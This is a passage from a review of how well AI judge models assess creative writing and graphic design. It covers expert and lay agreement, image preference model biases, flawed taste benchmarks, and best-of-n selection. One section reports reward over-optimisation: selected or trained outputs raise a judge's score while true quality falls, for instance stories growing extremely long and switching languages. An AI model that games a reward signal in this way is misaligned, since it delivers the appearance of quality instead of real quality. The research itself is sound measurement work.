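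Training did strengthen other habits. When asked which story was more creative, the judges increasingly favoured longer stories, and their answers depended more on the order in which they read the pair. They also became worse at telling a story from the same words in random order. Before training, OLMo-2 picked the real story as more creative 95% of the time and Zephyr 88%. After training, OLMo-2 picked it about 47% of the time, and one version of Zephyr chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. When asked which was better, every version picked the real story at least 88% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini suspect that Zephyr had come to treat "creative" as meaning "unusual". The judges in WritingPreferenceBench were told to choose by creativity, style and emotional effect, so the wording may have made the weaker ones less accurate.

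The study does not contradict the bias that Tutone and colleagues found. No judge read a human-written story or one from its own model family, so the experiment could not detect a preference for machine prose in general. The models were also far smaller than Llama 3.3 70B.

A preference for predictable prose is sometimes justified. When Nik Khah and Bahreini made Zephyr write less predictably, some of its stories stopped making sense, and they preferred the more predictable story in six of eight pairs. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) found something similar with individual phrases in *Death of the Novel(ty)*. They asked 26 professional writers to mark whether each phrase in a passage made sense, suited its context and felt new. The writers rejected 91% of the statistically rarest quarter of phrases as not creative. For example, GPT-5 described morning blessings said "in a whisper that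 embarrassed the chairs", a rare phrase that the writers thought did not fit. They did find the plain line "Even when you're here, you're not here", from a *New Yorker* story, creative.

The best judge models in that study did much better than chance at identifying phrases that writers found new, but struggled to identify phrases that did not fit. On a separate set of texts, the models' novelty ratings still matched expert writers' preferences better than statistical rarity did.

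### Experts and lay readers

Expert and lay readers can judge the same passage in opposite ways. For *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) recruited 28 writers, nearly all of them graduates or students of leading American creative writing programmes, to compete with AI models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors, such as Alice Munro and Kazuo Ishiguro. Three writers imitated each author, as did GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Writers and models received the same instructions: twenty extracts by the author, a description of the author's style and a summary of what the new passage should contain. Each passage was 200 to 450 words long.

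In another round, Chakrabarty and Dhillon bought the books of 30 living authors and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's work. The 28 writers and 131 college-educated readers recruited online then judged pairs of human and AI passages without knowing which passages were AI-generated. No writer judged a pair that included their own passage. Three writers and five readers judged each pair, and the majority in each group decided that group's verdict. The table shows how often each group preferred the AI passage.

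| Question and type of model | Experts | Lay readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better writing, model given instructions only | 17.3% | 56.0% |
| Better writing, model fine-tuned on the author | 62.2% | 68.9% |
| Closer to the author's style, instructions only | 28.0% | 47.3% |
| Closer to the author's style, fine-tuned | 81.1% | 80.0% |

When the models had only instructions, experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs. After the models were fine-tuned on an author's books, experts preferred the AI passage in 62% of pairs. Lay readers leaned towards the AI passages in both rounds, though their 56% in the first could be chance. A judge model that always chose the AI passage would therefore have agreed with lay readers more often than not in both rounds, but with experts only in the second.

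The two groups also gave different reasons. Lay readers praised passages that flowed well and were easy to follow. One complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for them. Experts wrote longer explanations and more often pointed to particular lines, the narrator's voice or how an image conveyed the theme. Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that experts came to prefer the fine-tuned writing because fine-tuning removed the clichés and ornate phrasing that had shown the text was machine-written. A judge trained on the experts' first round of choices might therefore learn mainly to penalise the style of 2024 models, and lose its accuracy once newer models no longer wrote that way.

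Experts agreed with one another on writing quality far more than lay readers did, with a kappa of 0.41 to 0.67 compared with 0.07 to 0.22. The typical figure for journal reviewers is 0.17. Some of the experts' agreement may come from similar training, since all of them lived in the United States and most had attended the same kind of programme. The task was also narrower than judging a submission, because it used short imitations with the content already fixed. The result therefore concerns taste in craft and is only weak evidence of how well experts agree on which stories are worth telling.

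Individual readers may differ even more than these two groups do. *SlopBench* (2026) cites work by Garbacea and colleagues, who calculated a separate ranking of language models for each of 115 people voting in an online arena. On average, each person's ranking had a correlation of 0.04 with the combined ranking. Another way of calculating the rankings gave 0.43, so some of the apparent disagreement comes from the method. The votes were also not specifically about fiction.

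### Enjoyment and kitsch

Readers can also enjoy a story while recognising its weaknesses. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller, 2026) tested this with kitsch, which it defines as work that has the outward features of art but is designed for mass appeal. Following the philosopher Tomas Kulka, the paper says kitsch relies on emotions that nearly everyone shares, presents them in a familiar form and adds little to how the audience sees its subject.

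In one study, GPT-4o summarised the premise of each of ten winning stories from a flash fiction competition, then wrote a new story from each summary alone. A group of 101 readers who did not know the stories' origins compared the pairs, saying which story they enjoyed more and which was kitschier. They preferred the AI story in 67% of 505 comparisons. They also rated it kitschier 59.5% of the time, but that figure depended heavily on which of four definitions of kitsch they had chosen. Readers who defined kitsch as emotionally charged content rated the AI story kitschier 85.1% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those who defined it as easy reading and 31.8% for those who defined it as bad art.

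Readers in the easy-reading group enjoyed the AI story 80% of the time when they thought it was kitschier, compared with 52% when they thought the human story was kitschier. The familiar qualities seem to have been part of what they enjoyed. The exact percentages are uncertain because the study used only ten pairs of stories and one AI model.

Klinge and colleagues argue that kitsch is an almost unavoidable result of how developers train language models. Learning to predict the next word favours conventional phrasing, and training on people's ratings then rewards whatever most of them like. They find it hard to imagine a training method that would avoid this. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's fine-tuned models are a partial counterexample, because training on one author's books produced passages that experts preferred to passages by trained writers. A defender of the kitsch argument could reply that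 those models borrowed a style someone else invented, which is how Kulka says kitsch works. But the human writers in the experiment were imitating the same authors, so the reply applies to them too. Settling this would take a test in which models and people write in styles of their own.

### What popular votes can teach a judge

A judge trained on popular votes can learn what a particular community tends to like. LitBench's trained models did this well enough to beat much larger general models, and a magazine whose readers resembled that forum could use one to make a first pass through its submissions. Their success rate on AI stories was only 57%, but individual lay readers are hard to predict. If the lay readers in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study chose each side of a pair about equally often, their kappa implies that two of them would agree 54% to 61% of the time. By the formula given earlier,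 even a perfect judge would then agree with any one of them only 63% to 73% of the time, on average.

Votes also reflect influences other than quality. Fein and colleagues note that people vote on Reddit partly for social reasons, and that the site's users are disproportionately male and educated. Early votes may attract later ones, as downloads did in the Music Lab experiment. Choosing pairs in which the winner was posted later prevents older stories from winning through longer exposure, but it does not stop early votes from attracting more. A judge trained on these votes would learn these influences along with readers' preferences.

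When expert and casual readers disagree, an AI judge trained on vote totals will tend to side with the larger group. An editor who wants a judge with expert taste needs to train it on experts' choices. She may need fewer choices from experts than from casual readers, because experts agree with each other more and so each choice carries more information.

Votes are even less useful for editorial taste. Both stories in a LitBench pair respond to a premise from the forum, and readers voted only on stories that people had chosen to write and post. The totals can help an editor identify a good ghost story, but not decide whether to publish a ghost story at all.

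## Judging images and graphic design

Developers used popular choices to train AI judges of images before they did the same for fiction, and they used many more choices for images. Since 2023, image preference models have scored AI-generated pictures by predicting how much people will like them, and developers use the scores to compare image generators and train new ones. In 2026, several teams studied how well these models, and general models acting as judges, agree with professional designers.

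### What image preference models reward

Three models from 2023 established the approach of scoring images by learning from human preferences. ImageReward learned from people who rated and ranked images, and PickScore from users who generated images for themselves and chose between them. HPS v2 (Human Preference Score) is a version of CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, trained further on people's choices. Its successor, HPS v2.1, learned from more than 640,000 comparisons. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *DesignTaste* that such a score indicates which image people prefer but not whether they liked the idea, the layout or something else.

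The scores also reward things that few people would call quality. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports a bias towards attractive faces in models trained on human preferences. Plain CLIP and another control, neither trained on those preferences, followed different patterns, which suggests that the bias came from people's choices. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that adjusting images to raise their HPS or ImageReward scores changed the people shown from varied ethnicities to White.

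Different preference models also push image generators towards different styles, even though they are all supposed to measure what people like. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) studied models that fill in missing parts of a picture. A model trained on HPS v2 scores produced glaring light, fussy detail and unnaturally vivid colours, while PickScore favoured dim light, simple compositions and muted colours.

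A model that has learned average preferences has trouble judging work that breaks the usual rules on purpose. *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (2025) tested this with photographs whose makers had chosen effects such as motion blur or heavy grain. The researchers wrote a prompt asking for each photograph's content and effect, then generated a clean image from the content alone. HPSv3, a later model in the HPS family, scored the clean image much higher than the photograph, even though the clean image lacked the effect the prompt requested. An art director who chose pictures by this score would lose most of those that break the rules on purpose.

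### How far designers agree

Judging graphic design involves typography, layout and the client's purpose as well as whether a picture is attractive. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) collected professional designers' judgements in a dataset called *TASTE*, which is unrelated to the benchmark of safety proposals with the same name. Ten designers with four to ten years of experience worked in two groups of five. For each brief, they compared designs such as posters, logos and flyers from four image generators, two at a time. They judged nine criteria, including overall preference, colour harmony and typography, with 80 briefs for each criterion.

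All five designers chose the same design in 17.3% of pairs. They split four to one in 36.1% and three to two in 46.6%. Two designers therefore agreed about 58% of the time, not far above chance. They agreed most (61%) on whether a design rendered the requested text correctly and least (55%) on colour harmony. Under the assumptions used earlier for the two editors, a perfect judge could expect to match one designer about 70% of the time and the majority of five about 83%.

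Even with this much disagreement, designers seem to share a weak common ranking and depart from it individually, rather than splitting into camps with opposing tastes. Zhu and colleagues looked for cycles, where a majority prefers design A to B, B to C and C to A. Random voting would produce a cycle for 21% of briefs, and rival camps should produce more, but the actual rates were between 6% and 15%. Nobody judged a pair twice, so it is unclear whether the individual departures are slips or settled personal taste.

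Zhu and colleagues then tested nine existing systems against the majority vote. HPS v2.1 matched it most often, in 54.3% of cases, and an older aesthetic scorer matched it least often, in 49.9%. Six of the other seven were open models that can read both images and text. These models often chose by position instead of content. When the researchers swapped the two images, the models picked the same position again in 44% to 87% of pairs. When a model chose the same image both times, it agreed with the designers 55% to 66% of the time. The test included none of the strongest commercial models.

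A small model trained on the designers' own choices scored 61.1%, roughly as well as another designer would. Zhu and colleagues compare this with a "single-rater ceiling" of 74.1%, but that ceiling is inflated because it counts each designer's own vote as part of the majority the designer has to match. Even five people choosing at random would score 69% by this measure. If each designer has to match the other four instead, with ties counting as half, the vote splits imply a score of about 60%. The model was still a poor judge, since it picked the winner in only 65.3% of the pairs on which all five designers agreed.

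### Noticing a flaw and naming it

*AUV-BENCH* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems can judge how good a design is and explain what is wrong with it, using 1,395 web pages. Three professional designers rated each page from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as layout, colour and consistency. Their agreement averaged 0.37 on Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa.

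The rankings of seven leading models correlated at 0.50 to 0.57 with the average of the designers' ratings, which Deng and colleagues call moderate. A person would do about as well. Given how much the ratings varied, a fourth designer's ratings would correlate at roughly 0.5 with the average of the other three, and a perfect judge's at about 0.8. The models were less accurate about the level of quality, missing the designers' average by 0.8 to 1.25 points on a five-point scale. General models had the same weakness when judging management research pitches.

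These judges did much better than those in Zhu and colleagues' test, partly because they were stronger models and partly because the material was easier to rank. Web pages from hundreds of sites vary much more in quality than designs by four good generators for the same brief. LitBench and WritingPreferenceBench differed in the same way.

For the diagnosis task, a program damaged 660 pages by breaking one or more of 13 design rules, for instance by spacing elements unevenly or mixing typefaces. The model saw both versions of a page and had to pick the damaged one, name every category of rule broken and mark every affected area, with no false alarms. In a separate task, it received the damaged page's code and its own diagnosis and tried to repair the page.

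| Model | Correlation with designers' ratings | Picked the damaged version | Complete diagnosis | Successful repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56 | 91.1% | 24.7% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.55 | 87.6% | 19.4% | 65.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.57 | 83.8% | 15.2% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.54 | 79.5% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.54 | 81.2% | 2.9% | 70.0% |

Opus 5 almost always noticed which version was worse but could fully explain why in only a quarter of cases. When Deng and colleagues had two Qwen models rate the damaged pages, the overall score stayed the same for about 85% of them.

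Models could sometimes repair a page without seeing the problem. Kimi K3 repaired 53.8% of pages even without the screenshot, so it was probably finding irregularities in the code. Qwen3.8-Max relied more on the screenshot, and its repair rate fell from 54.7% to 25.3% without it. An accurate diagnosis raised repair rates by 9 to 24 percentage points for all three models that Deng and colleagues studied, while a wrong one lowered Kimi K3's rate by 17.5 points.

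The 24.7% result is hard to interpret because no designer attempted the diagnosis task. A person might also miss one of several flaws or draw a box that overlaps too little with the official one. The task covers only a narrow part of design. A program can check a rule that limits the number of typefaces on a page, so finding a violation takes a trained eye more than taste.

An, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Graphic Design Aesthetics?*, found a similar pattern with somewhat older models. They took professional designs, moved elements or changed fonts and colours at random, and asked people whether the result had a flaw of a given kind. GPT-5, the best model, matched their verdict 72.5% of the time. It chose the faulty region from four options, one of which was that nothing was wrong, 69.9% of the time. When it had to draw a box around the flaw, the area its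 box shared with the correct one averaged less than 20% of the total area the two boxes covered.

Models that reason at length did no better than the others, but further training helped. When An and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model on 30,000 questions, with explanations that linked each flaw to a place in the design, its overlap rose from 5% to 22%, slightly above GPT-5's. They left creativity out of their benchmark because they considered it too subjective.

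### Against prize-winning designs

DesignTaste, published in November 2026, attempts to measure that missing quality. Chen, Li and colleagues started with 100 posters chosen in a 2025 competition for Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and 303 winners of the 2026 Art Directors Club (ADC) awards, which cover packaging, books, branding and other fields. For each work, a model wrote a short brief that gave the subject and purpose but left the appearance open. One brief was for a poster announcing a swimming parade on Vienna's Danube Canal and making clear that participants needed a ticket.

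Six image generators each produced one design per brief. A judge model scored each generated design and each winner separately, without being told which was which, from 0 to 10 on five qualities. Originality counts for 30% of the overall score. The table shows how far each generator's average score was above or below the winners' average on a 100-point scale.

| Generator | Originality, posters | Originality, ADC | Overall, posters | Overall, ADC |
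|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArtArk | −5.8 | −4.4 | +1.4 | +0.4 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst | −13.6 | −6.2 | −2.4 | −0.6 |
| GPT-Image-2 | −14.3 | −6.9 | −3.2 | −0.9 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 Flare | −15.7 | −9.5 | −3.6 | −2.2 |
| Nano Banana Pro | −11.8 | −7.9 | −3.1 | −3.3 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | −15.4 | −15.0 | −5.8 | −7.8 |

Originality was the only quality on which all six generators scored below the winners in both sets. On posters, all six beat the winners on visual organisation. This fits the idea that image generators have craft taste but lack the judgement to find an unexpected approach. The result is weaker than it looks in the table, because the only scorer was GPT-6.1 Sol, the model that had also written the briefs, and no designer checked its scores.

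The AI judge's scores suggest that its taste differs from that of the juries. It gave the prize-winning poster for the swimming parade 67 points and all six generated alternatives more, from 69.5 to 82.5. Four of the six received exactly 74, so the scores also did little to tell them apart. The judge was instructed not to favour polish, but if it still prefers tidy layouts, it would mark down winners that broke the rules on purpose, much as HPSv3 marked down grainy photographs. If it also favours machine work, as some judges do with prose, the true gap in originality could be larger than the one it measured.

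The winners were also at a disadvantage because the judge saw only the first image on each work's award page, which might be a detail or a still from a film. All six generators outscored the winners in experiential design, where a single picture conveys little of the work, but scored below them in illustration, packaging and lettering, where one picture can show most of it. The experiential design category had four tasks.

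ArtArk's overall lead needs particular caution. It was the only generator that beat the winners overall, and the link to the benchmark's code goes to a GitHub account called ArtArk-AI. The researchers list affiliations with Tsinghua University, and the main text of their paper does not explain the connection. ArtArk's developers may have been involved in the tests, though the shared name does not prove it. The lead is also small. On the ADC tasks, it disappears if originality's weight in the score rises from 30% to more than about 36%.

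When a paper tests its own system, using human judges makes the scores harder to dismiss but does not remove the conflict of interest. For *Design Anything, Design at Scale* (2026), twelve designers made 1,019 blind comparisons between designs from the paper's system and designs from rival systems, choosing the set they would hand to a client. They preferred the paper's system in 82% of comparisons with one rival. Against the strongest rival, they preferred it in 51% of comparisons and the rival in 37%, and the rest were ties. The study compared only AI systems, so we cannot tell from it how any of them would do against a professional.

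### How a taste benchmark can mislead

In *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report serious faults in their own benchmark, TasteBench. It contains 250 pairs of items, such as posters, logos, book covers and technical diagrams, and three experts chose the better item in each pair. Five models agreed with the experts 94.8% to 97.2% of the time, which looks like near-perfect taste.

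The better item was listed first in 95.6% of the pairs, so a program that always chose the first item would match Claude Sonnet 5's score without looking at anything. Wu and colleagues shuffled the order before testing the models, so it did not inflate the models' scores, but it would mislead anyone who used the original files. A second program, which only searched the filenames for telltale words, scored 91.2%.

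Shuffling and renaming files can fix those two faults, but most of the pairs were also too easy. The experts were unanimous on 247 of the 250, and all five models were right on all 170 pairs about brands, books and technology. The models differed only on the 80 pairs of visual designs, where they scored from 83.8% to 91.3%, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way.

Easy pairs inflate models' scores and also hide differences between them. Suppose two models get all 170 easy pairs right, but one scores 60% on the remaining 80 pairs and the other scores 80%. Their overall scores are 87.2% and 93.6%, so a 20-point gap shrinks to about 6 points.

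Readers can look for the same faults in any test of taste without access to its data. They can check whether its makers report the score of a rule that involves no judgement, such as always choosing the first item, the longer text or the brighter picture. That score should be close to 50%. If the makers report no such score, shuffling the items or asking about each pair in both orders at least guards against the position fault. Deng and colleagues shuffled the items, and Zhu and colleagues asked in both orders.

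The rate of expert agreement is just as informative. If it is close to 100%, the pairs are probably too easy, and a perfect score by every model means that the test has not measured the skill, as Wu and colleagues say of their own book and brand pairs. If agreement is close to 50%, as it was among Zhu and colleagues' designers, a model's low score may be due more to unreliable labels than to the model's judgment. Results for each subject area are more useful than a single average, which can hide both problems.

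TasteBench accepted a pair only if at least 60% of its experts agreed, but this rule could never exclude a pair. When three experts choose between two items, at least two of them (67%) always agree.

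## What happens when a model picks the best of thousands of outputs

Many of the judge models in the last two sections picked the better of two works less than two-thirds of the time, so they would be little help to an editor choosing between two stories. But in one night a program can write a thousand stories and a judge model can score them all, so perhaps quantity can make up for weak judgement. In the knockout tournaments described earlier, a larger pool made it harder for a weak judge to find the single best idea. An editor would usually settle for a very good story, though, so the average quality of the judge's pick matters more to her than whether it is the best in the pool.

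### Generating many and keeping one

Suppose a model writes *n* stories, a judge model scores each one and the editor keeps the story with the highest score. Assume that true quality follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) and that each score equals true quality plus random error. If the scores have a correlation of *r* with true quality, then on average:

gain = *r* × expected maximum of *n* draws

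The gain is how many standard deviations the chosen story is above the average one. The expected maximum is how far, on average, the best of *n* random draws from a bell curve lies above the mean. It is 1.54 standard deviations for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The table also shows the probability that a judge with each correlation picks the better of two random stories, which is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

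| Judge's correlation with quality | Picks the better of two | Gain, best of 10 | Gain, best of 100 | Gain, best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 0.6 | 70% | 0.92 | 1.50 | 1.94 |
| 0.75 | 77% | 1.15 | 1.88 | 2.43 |
| 1 (perfect) | 100% | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

A judge with a correlation of 0.3 gains 0.46 from ten stories. Doubling the correlation raises the gain to 0.92, about as much as the weaker judge gains from a thousand stories (0.97). The weaker judge would need about four million stories to match a perfect judge who reads ten. Each tenfold increase in the number of stories adds less than the one before, while doubling the correlation always doubles the gain. Once stories cost almost nothing to produce, better judgement is therefore worth more than extra stories.

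The weaker judge gains so little because its favourite story's high score is mostly luck. At a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the random errors is ten times the variance of quality, and only 9% (*r*²) of a story's lead in score comes from higher quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives this relation and describes selection as divided between quality and noise in proportion to their variances.

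The formula gives gains in standard deviations, so if the stories are much alike, even a large gain may be too small for a reader to notice. This may explain why readers in Fein and colleagues' follow-up only modestly preferred the highest-ranked of 64 AI stories to the lowest-ranked. If their judge had a correlation of 0.3, the top story should have been about 1.4 standard deviations better than the bottom one. Either the correlation was lower, or the stories differed too little for readers to agree on which was better.

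### When more selection makes the result worse

The formula assumes that a judge is as accurate among the best-scoring stories as among ordinary ones, which is often false. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 AI answers to open-ended requests. Scores from reward models and judge models correlated less well with the average human rating when answers were similar in quality, and also when people disagreed about them. A judge choosing among hundreds of competent drafts will probably do worse than its overall correlation suggests.

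Under the formula, a weak judge wastes effort but never does harm, because the gain always grows with *n*. Gao and colleagues found that in practice quality can fall. Human labels were too expensive for their purpose, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people, and its scores counted as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and used each of them to pick the best of *n* answers. As *n* grew, true quality rose, levelled off and then declined. Researchers call this over-optimisation. The results fitted a simple curve:

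true gain = *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* = √(ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*)

Here *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the judge. Quality peaks when *d* reaches α/2β. If the peak is at *n* = 1,000, where *d* is 2.43, then picking the best of 60,000 (*d* = 3.16) loses about 9% of the peak gain. Gao and colleagues chose the curve using values of *n* up to 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to 60,000.

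Random error cannot cause such a decline, so the judge must also make systematic errors that matter more at the extremes. For example, a judge may slightly overrate long stories. This does little damage among ten drafts of similar length, but among 10,000 the winner may be far too long.

Training a model to raise a judge's score causes the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it even for methods that train on people's choices without a separate reward model.

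More training data for the judge helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They trained smaller judges on 600 to 300,000 of its choices, then had each judge pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. The highest true quality each judge could reach rose with the square root of the logarithm of the number of training choices. By that formula, another improvement as large as the one from 600 to 300,000 choices would take about 1.2 billion choices. The pattern held even when noise reversed a third of the training choices.

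Over-optimisation also occurs in fiction. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write 1,000-word stories. Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for a human expert, and its marks out of 100 were treated as the stories' true quality. Training directly on Opus's marks improved the stories by 39 points. When Qwen3-8B itself was the judge, with the same marking instructions, Opus's marks rose at first and then fell within a few hundred training steps. Even at their peak, they had risen by only about 3 points, or 8% of the gain from training on them directly.

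Rewriting the judge's instructions between rounds of training helped only once. By the later rounds, the small judge was giving the stories almost full marks, although the expert's marks had stopped rising. In another run, the expert's marks dropped sharply when the stories became extremely long and switched between languages. Training on the expert's own marks also made the stories too alike after a certain point, and Ye and Benton had to choose by hand when to stop training.

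### Repeated metaphors and plots

Homogenisation, the drift of outputs towards the same few styles or ideas, weakens selection because a judge gains little from choosing among near-copies. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models to respond to 100 open-ended requests 50 times each, with settings that allow a lot of random variation. They scored the similarity of answers by comparing numerical representations of their meaning. Unrelated answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, so using several models would widen an editor's choice less than she might expect. Two of Alibaba's models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

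Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that unrelated answers are a poor comparison, because any two metaphors about time will have a lot in common. They found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, compared with at least 61% of all same-request pairs in the original study. On this measure, the effect is real but much smaller than it first appeared.

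They also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. This may not mean that models are less imaginative than people, who have compared time to a river since antiquity. Nobody has measured how often people would do so if given the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues discarded a small pilot with online workers because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

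Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI fiction in *StoryScope*. They had a model infer a writing prompt from each of 10,272 published short stories, then gave the prompts to five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Another model described every story by its narrative choices, such as how often it jumped in time and whether the hero's decisions settled the ending. These choices were enough to separate human from AI stories with a score of 93.2 out of 100, without any information about style. The AI stories tended to explain their themes and follow a single tidy plot, while the human stories had more flashbacks and more morally ambiguous heroes.

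The five models' stories also clustered more tightly than the human stories. The human stories' combinations of choices had an average rarity score of 0.71, compared with 0.49 for the AI stories. AI stories outnumbered human ones five to one, so human choices would look rarer unless the calculation corrected for this. Editors had also selected the human stories for publication, while the AI stories were first attempts.

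*AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (Wilkens, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, which found that the same plot elements recurred across different AI versions of a story, whereas human plots rarely recurred. Image generators also repeat themselves. In *ACVA-Bench* (2026), GPT-Image-2 kept drawing rings and hearts for "marriage", although another model depicted it differently.

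### Loops with no person involved

These habits become stronger when models work from each other's output. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025), one model drew a picture from a text prompt and another described the picture. The description became the next prompt, and this repeated for 100 rounds. One chain began with a prime minister studying strategy documents and ended with a luxurious red room.

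Hintze and colleagues ran 700 chains from 100 starting prompts, picked by a search that favoured dissimilar prompts. The final descriptions fell into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and palatial interiors, which the researchers call "visual elevator music". Making the descriptions more random changed how much the picture varied between rounds but not the kinds of scene the chains settled on. All sixteen pairings of four image generators with four describing models also settled on clusters of similar images. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) reports that a similar loop mostly stabilised within a few rounds.

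The number 12 is less exact than it sounds, because the method sorts any collection into groups, and some of the groups were broad, such as "domestic scenes and food". The models were also old and small by late 2026 standards. Hintze and colleagues compare the drift to the way people gradually reshape a story to fit their expectations as they pass it on from memory, but they did not test this with a chain of people. The loop had no step for choosing between pictures, so the experiment shows drift without selection.

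For *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues recreated the website Picbreeder with a model choosing the pictures instead of people. On the original site, which ran from 2008 to about 2016, visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing their favourites from a small set of random variations, then published the results for others to build on. In 2,000 sessions, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose from 15 pictures at each of 20 steps. Higher scores in the table are better. The first column measures how well the published pictures cover 1,824 familiar kinds of object, and the other two measure variety.

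| Who chose | Familiar objects | Variety of appearance | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Gemini | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Gemini, with a quarter of its picks replaced by random actions | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 |
| Gemini, with 1,000 invented personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Human visitors | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

Gemini's pictures were almost as recognisable as the human ones but no more varied than those from random choice. It kept returning to a few favourites, such as foxes and fishbones, so its collections contained dozens of near-copies. People made bigger leaps, in one case evolving a face into an eye, then a frog, then a car. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse than 2.5 Pro, so greater general ability did not solve the problem.

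### Several judges

Averaging several judges' scores cancels some of their random error. If *k* judges each have a correlation of *r* with true quality, and each pair of judges has a correlation of *c* with each other, then:

correlation of the average with quality = *r*√*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*c*)

Averaging the scores of five judges, each with a correlation of 0.3 and independent errors (*c* = 0.09), raises the correlation to 0.58 and nearly doubles the gain from selection. If the judges have learned from similar data and their scores correlate at 0.7, averaging five raises it only to 0.34, and adding more judges cannot raise it above 0.36. Averaging also does not remove systematic errors that the judges share, which can cause over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), cited by Aouad and colleagues, concluded that groups of reward models reduce over-optimisation but do not eliminate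 it.

This remedy needs no new human judgements, but the judges still depend on the human choices they learned from. It works best if the judges learned from different people.

### Fresh expert feedback

Training changes the kind of stories a model writes, so the judge ends up scoring stories unlike those it learned from. Ye and Benton therefore paused training at regular intervals, asked the expert to mark a batch of the latest stories, and trained the judge further on those marks and the expert's written reasons. This recovered about 80% of the possible gain with up to 20 times fewer expert judgements than training on the expert's marks directly, and the full gain with three times fewer. A judge trained only on the marks went wrong sooner. When they trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan AI safety experiments, the method recovered the full gain with ten times fewer judgements.

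If the expert were a person, this remedy would depend on human taste more than any other tested. The 80% result for stories implies roughly 7,500 expert judgements. At ten minutes each, including the written reasons, that would take one editor about 1,250 hours. The feedback also has to arrive early, because Ye and Benton found over-optimisation hard to reverse.

### Asking for variety

Rewording the request takes less computation. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternatives to "write a metaphor about" a topic, and all five made the answers more varied, as measured by their numerical representations. The most effective one told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, and it nearly tripled one measure of variety across all 15 models. Among answers with an identifiable idea, the share that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. However, the number of different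 ideas did not clearly rise, and nobody checked whether the new metaphors were any good.

When Wilkens asked GPT-5 simply to write the first chapter of a literary novel, the chapters had an average similarity to one another of 0.682, compared with 0.635 for 258 novels that had won or been shortlisted for major prizes. A longer prompt, which asked for a plan and included an invented author's biography, lowered the figure to 0.580, so these chapters varied more than the prize novels did. They were also slightly more similar to the prize novels than the chapters from the short prompt were. The comparison is rough because it sets single chapters against whole books, and Wilkens did not test which part of the longer prompt made the difference. The variety came partly from human taste, since the biographies imitated real authors whom prize juries had picked. Chapters written from the same biography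 had a similarity of 0.71.

Earle and colleagues got more variety from random choices and invented personalities, but both had drawbacks. Random choices made the pictures less sharp and, when half or more of the choices were random, harder to recognise. With 1,000 personalities, Gemini matched people on variety of meaning, but 10% to 20% of the collection was noisy, mostly grey patterns that meant nothing to a person. The measure of variety relied on captions written by a model, which probably described such patterns in many different ways.

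An explicit reward for diversity could be over-optimised in the same way. Hintze and colleagues suggest rewarding novelty inside the loop but did not try it. Their search for dissimilar starting prompts produced variety, but the loop then removed it. A program can measure whether two stories differ, but someone still has to judge whether the difference is valuable.

### Leaving the last choice to a person

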